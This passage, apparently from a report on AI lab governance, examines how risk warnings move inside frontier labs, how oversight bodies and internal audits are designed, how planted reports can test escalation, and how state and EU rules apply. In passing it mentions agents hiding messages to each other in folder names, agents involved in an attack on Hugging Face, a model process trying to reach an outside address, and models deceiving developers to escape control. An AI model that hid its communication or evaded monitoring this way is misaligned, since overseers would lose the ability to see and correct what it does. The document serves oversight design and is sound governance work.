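| | Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) |
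|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a release? | No. It makes recommendations, and leadership can decide without it | Yes, it can delay one | Approves jointly with the chief executive |
| Does it own the safety requirements? | No, it advises on them | No, it oversees them | Partly. The officer proposes changes and the board approves them |
| Is it free of schedule and cost? | Not clearly, since it is made up of company staff | Largely, since its members do not run projects | No. In October 2024 the job went to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer |
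| Does it have its own experts? | It can ask company teams for more tests | It relies mainly on what the company reports | Relies on company teams |

None of the three meets all the Board's criteria. OpenAI's advisory group sees the technical evidence but has no power to refuse. The committee that can refuse sees mostly what the company brings it. At Anthropic, Kaplan has both technical knowledge and a say in the decision. He is a co-founder and probably understands the company's models better than any outside director would, but he also shares responsibility for making them more capable. Google DeepMind refers serious findings to councils of senior staff, who face a similar conflict.

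The policies also focus on releases, while the 2026 failures happened during testing. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test run continue. An authority that decided what counts as an anomaly could have made that decision instead. The July 7 restart would have needed approval from an authority that verified readiness. That authority might still have missed the danger, but someone with no deadline to meet would have had to review the restart.

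OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak monitoring. An independent technical authority could have refused to let tests run without proper monitoring only if a written rule required it. NASA and the Navy had detailed engineering standards to enforce, while many of the labs' standards are still vague. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies in their study below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Most scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, which would have included agents writing messages to each other as folder names.

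Some companies also measure their risk relative to what competitors are doing, according to Stelling and colleagues. This would undermine even a well-designed authority with its own budget and no responsibility for the schedule, because a rival's release could lower the standard it has to apply. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. The Board would give the authority control of the standard, so that people who want an exception cannot get one by rewriting the rule.

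Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that labs should have auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They would check whether the lab's risk management works, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett accepts that auditors add friction, that management can capture them, and that they must be skilled enough to recognize when a practice isn't working.

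Internal auditors would not own requirements or grant waivers, so they correspond to the Navy's verifiers, not its technical authority. OpenAI's board committee can already delay a release, and auditors could read the logs, interview staff and tell the committee what the company's briefing left out. Embedded evaluators can do part of this, but only while the company lets them. Executives would find it harder to remove an auditor whom only the board could dismiss, but that auditor would still need a board member who understood the findings.

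## How could a lab protect its secrets and still move risk information?

Auditors and safety officers need facts that a lab has good reasons to guard. A lab could ease this conflict by restricting the information a thief would want while sharing more freely what decision-makers need.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sorting the information a company reports to outsiders by who may see it. Development details, such as architectures and reward functions, would go only to governments. Test results, incidents, near misses and safety measures would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. A lab could sort information for its own staff in a similar way.

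| Information | Value to a thief | Value to a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High | Low, since nobody needs a copy to judge a risk |
| A note that a model did something odd, and when | Low | High |
| An engineer's dissent from a test result | Low | High |
| A design change that makes the model's reasoning harder to read | High | High |
| A way around a safeguard | High | High |

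The last two rows are the hard part. Kolt and colleagues expect the categories to overlap a good deal and don't offer a precise definition to separate them. They give the example of alignment techniques, which reduce risk but also count as a model capability.

Serious warnings often involve trade secrets, because explaining why a model misbehaved can mean explaining how the lab trained it. Suppose an engineer thinks a new scoring rule is teaching a model to hide its errors, but the rule is secret. If she leaves it out and writes only that "a training change may affect honesty", an executive can't tell how worried to be.

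A researcher can often report the effect of a change without revealing the recipe. For example, she could write that monitors could follow the model's reasoning in 90% of tasks before the change and 60% after it. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that companies could publish computing power figures in a normalized form that shows the trend but not the amounts. An executive can decide to stop a run based on the effect. But anyone who checks whether the effect is real, or tries to fix it, also needs the recipe, so a few people have to see both.

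### Five design choices

A lab could **clear a small group for every compartment**, so that its members could compare records that no single team may see together. Each member would be a valuable target for spies, and the lab would have to take experienced researchers away from other work. The group is most likely to fail through overload. If 40 teams each send five reports a week, and reading one properly takes an hour, five readers would each spend 40 hours a week reading. They would soon skim, or ask teams to send only serious reports, which would leave teams filtering the information again, as the group was meant to prevent.

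A lab could link each risk report to the logs behind it and let anyone who disagrees with the conclusion add a paragraph that nobody else may edit. The logs contain secrets and every copy could be stolen, so they should stay where they are stored and readers should open them there. This makes reading slower, and readers may never open the link, just as Columbia's managers could overlook the small type at the bottom of a slide. The lab could ask whoever makes the decision to write down the best evidence against that decision, which is difficult to do without reading the logs.

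**Time limits for escalation.** OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies to alerts from its monitoring system. A lab could also give a team one day to explain an anomaly that a person reports. Any report still open after that would go to decision-makers automatically. They would get more interruptions, many of them about harmless faults. The time limit should run from the first record of the event, not from when someone calls it an anomaly. NASA's booster project never used that word for eroded seals. Teams might close reports just before the deadline without explaining them, but a lab could detect this by checking how many close in the final hour.

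A lab could require every summary to state what it omits. California's SB 53 sets a similar rule for published documents. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Inside a lab, a summary could state that it omits the scoring rule and that someone in the cleared group has read the rule. A spy who saw this would still learn that there is a scoring rule to look for. Authors may also fall back on a stock phrase such as "some details omitted for security", and they can't list evidence that never reached them.

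**Power to halt a run until someone reads a report.** A member of the cleared group could stop a run until a named executive had read the report and recorded a decision. This is weaker than an independent technical authority's veto, because the executive could read the report and restart the run, but she couldn't later claim that nobody had told her. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a six-hour halt of a 100,000-chip cluster costs $1.2 million. At that price, people may hesitate to use the power, and a tired executive may approve the restart without reading the report.

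A lab could introduce the time limit and the duty to state omissions within weeks and with little effort. Neither measure connects evidence from different compartments, so a heavily compartmentalized lab would still need the cleared group.

### One network request in two labs

An invented example shows how these choices work together. An engineer notices that a process in a training run tried to contact an address outside the company, but the firewall blocked it. Two weeks earlier, an evaluator on another team saw an older checkpoint do the same thing and logged it as a fault in the test. The engineer and the evaluator can't read each other's records.

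In a compartmentalized lab without the new rules, the report might travel like this:

| Hour | What happens | Hand-offs so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer sees the blocked request | 0 |
| 2 | She sends a ticket to the infrastructure team, without the model's name because it is secret | 1 |
| 20 | Infrastructure finds no fault and passes the ticket to security | 2 |
| 72 | Security waits 48 hours for permission to read the logs, finds no intruder, and informs the team that studies model behavior | 3 |
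| 124 | That team also waits 48 hours for permission, then tells the head of safety that the cause is unknown | 4 |
| 168 | The executive's weekly summary lists "one network anomaly, contained" | 5 |

At hour 96, the executive approved the next stage of training. Nobody behaved badly, but people spent 96 of the 168 hours waiting for permission to read logs. The evaluator's record never came up, because nobody who handled the ticket could search for it.

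In the redesigned lab, the engineer sends her report and a link to the log to the cleared group at hour 1. A reader there searches the other compartments, finds the evaluator's record, and halts the run at hour 4. At hour 5 the executive receives a two-page report with links to both records, a notice that the run's scoring rule has been left out, and a dissent from the run's leader, who blames a faulty software update. By hour 7 the executive has read the report and decided to keep the run stopped until someone has tested his explanation.

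In the second lab, the warning took two hand-offs and seven hours, compared with five hand-offs and 168 hours in the first. If each hand-off has a 90% chance of preserving the crucial fact, the chance that it survives all of them rises from 59% to 81%. The second lab also gave only one more person permission to read the secret logs, while the first gave it to two more teams.

The hours are assumptions, so they show where delays arise but not how much time a real lab would save. In the redesigned lab, if the cleared reader had accepted the run leader's explanation at hour 3, nobody else would have reviewed the report. The engineer should therefore keep the right to take it to someone else. Both versions also assume that she reports the request even though the firewall has already blocked it.

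### Testing the system with planted reports

Planted cases can test how well warnings pass between people, as well as how well a model reviews transcripts. A few trusted people would write realistic reports of invented anomalies and enter them where real reports begin, such as in a log, an engineer's ticket or an evaluator's results. Some reports should come in pairs that look harmless separately and matter only when someone connects them. The testers should decide beforehand what counts as a warning getting through. A good standard is that the decision-maker can name the danger and the main doubt about it.

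Suppose 14 of 20 planted reports reach the decision-makers within a day. The estimate is 70%, but with so few reports, luck has a large effect. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% interval with this formula, where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of reports and *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

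If 14 of 20 warnings arrive (*p* = 0.7, *n* = 20), the interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the lab might be losing half its warnings or only one in seven. Even if all 20 arrived, the interval would extend down to 84%.

Small tests find only large faults. For example, a lab that wants 90% of warnings to arrive might send 20 test warnings and investigate if 15 or fewer get through.

| True share of warnings that arrive | Chance that the test prompts an investigation |
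|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 50% | Over 99% |

If the true share fell from 90% to 80%, the lab would be losing twice as many warnings, but the test would probably miss the change. With 200 planted reports and a cutoff of 172, it would catch the same fall about 99% of the time. Planting 200 reports at four a week would take about a year, and the lab may have reorganized by then. Staff who repeatedly get false alarms may also start to doubt real ones.

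A small test is better at showing where warnings stop than precisely how many are lost. If each of the six lost reports was equally likely to stop at any of five hand-offs, the chance that five or more would stop at the same one is under 1%. A lab that saw this pattern would have good reason to examine that hand-off.

Someone who knows about the test has to be on call, so that a planted report doesn't halt a real run for hours. A good score would show that the route works, but not that people will use it under pressure. A manager may readily pass on an invented fault that has no consequences for him, yet withhold a real one that threatens a launch.

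### What the rules require

Governments have begun to regulate how labs handle risk information, mostly by requiring them to tell outsiders more. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. California and Illinois have also passed laws, including Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU and California rules with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

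| Rule | Inside the company | To outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People responsible for risk at every level, with the information they need | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; reports on each model to the EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Governance practices the company designs itself; an anonymous reporting channel | Incident reports within 15 days; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
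| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework the company reviews itself | Incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly summaries; a redacted audit report |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and a board committee, both voluntary | An external auditor, also voluntary |

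The EU Code is the most specific about a company's internal structure. A company can meet its standard on responsibility by having a board committee oversee risk and the executives who run research or products manage it day to day. At least one other executive, who does not run research or products, must monitor how they manage it. Anthropic put its chief science officer in charge of its safety policy in 2024, which would not satisfy this condition by itself. An internal audit function or equivalent must also give the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

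The Code lists "access to information and knowledge" among the resources these people must have, alongside staff, money and computing power. That comes close to a rule against structural secrecy, although the Code doesn't specify which reports they must see or how soon. It also calls for companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because information about an incident may already be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

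SB 53 affects how risk information moves inside a lab mainly through the anonymous reporting channel it requires of large developers. They must share employees' reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any the employee has accused, and must update the employee monthly. This lets reports bypass middle managers, but slowly. OpenAI staff first saw the agents' message board about six and a half weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so a quarterly briefing could have come too late. The law also limits the channel to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the training engineer in the invented example might not qualify.

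New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It therefore does the least of the three state laws to help warnings move inside a company. Its 72-hour deadline is the same as Illinois's and much shorter than California's, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

None of these deadlines can speed up a warning inside a company, because they start only when the company knows something. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and the EU Code's runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Illinois may be stricter, because its 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has yet drawn that conclusion. The law doesn't settle whether a company has learned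 a fact when only one engineer knows it.

The California and Illinois laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. Most kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. A blocked network request would not qualify. The EU Code goes somewhat further by treating a near miss as a possible reason to update the report on a model. But companies write those reports for models they place on the market, so an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack might not have one.

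Regulators also receive filtered information. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York require summaries of risk from internal use, not the test data behind them, and provide no independent way to verify the summaries. State officials are therefore one step further from the evidence than the lab's own executives. The California agency that receives these summaries must also limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", so it could develop the same compartmentalization it is supposed to detect in labs. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

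Illinois has the strongest check of the three states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law as the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety framework. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on site and forbid notes or copies. A lab makes the same compromise when it leaves logs in their compartment and lets a cleared reader open them there.

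The audit tests compliance only with the section of the law on safety frameworks, and the anonymous channel is in another section. The company also writes the framework, so the auditor can't enforce quick escalation of anomalies unless the company has promised it. An auditor assessing internal controls could still ask for the results of planted reports, which would reveal more than an organization chart.

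President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The controls and the committee could help warnings move within a company, depending on what each company uses them for. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so a company that let its controls lapse would face no penalty under it.
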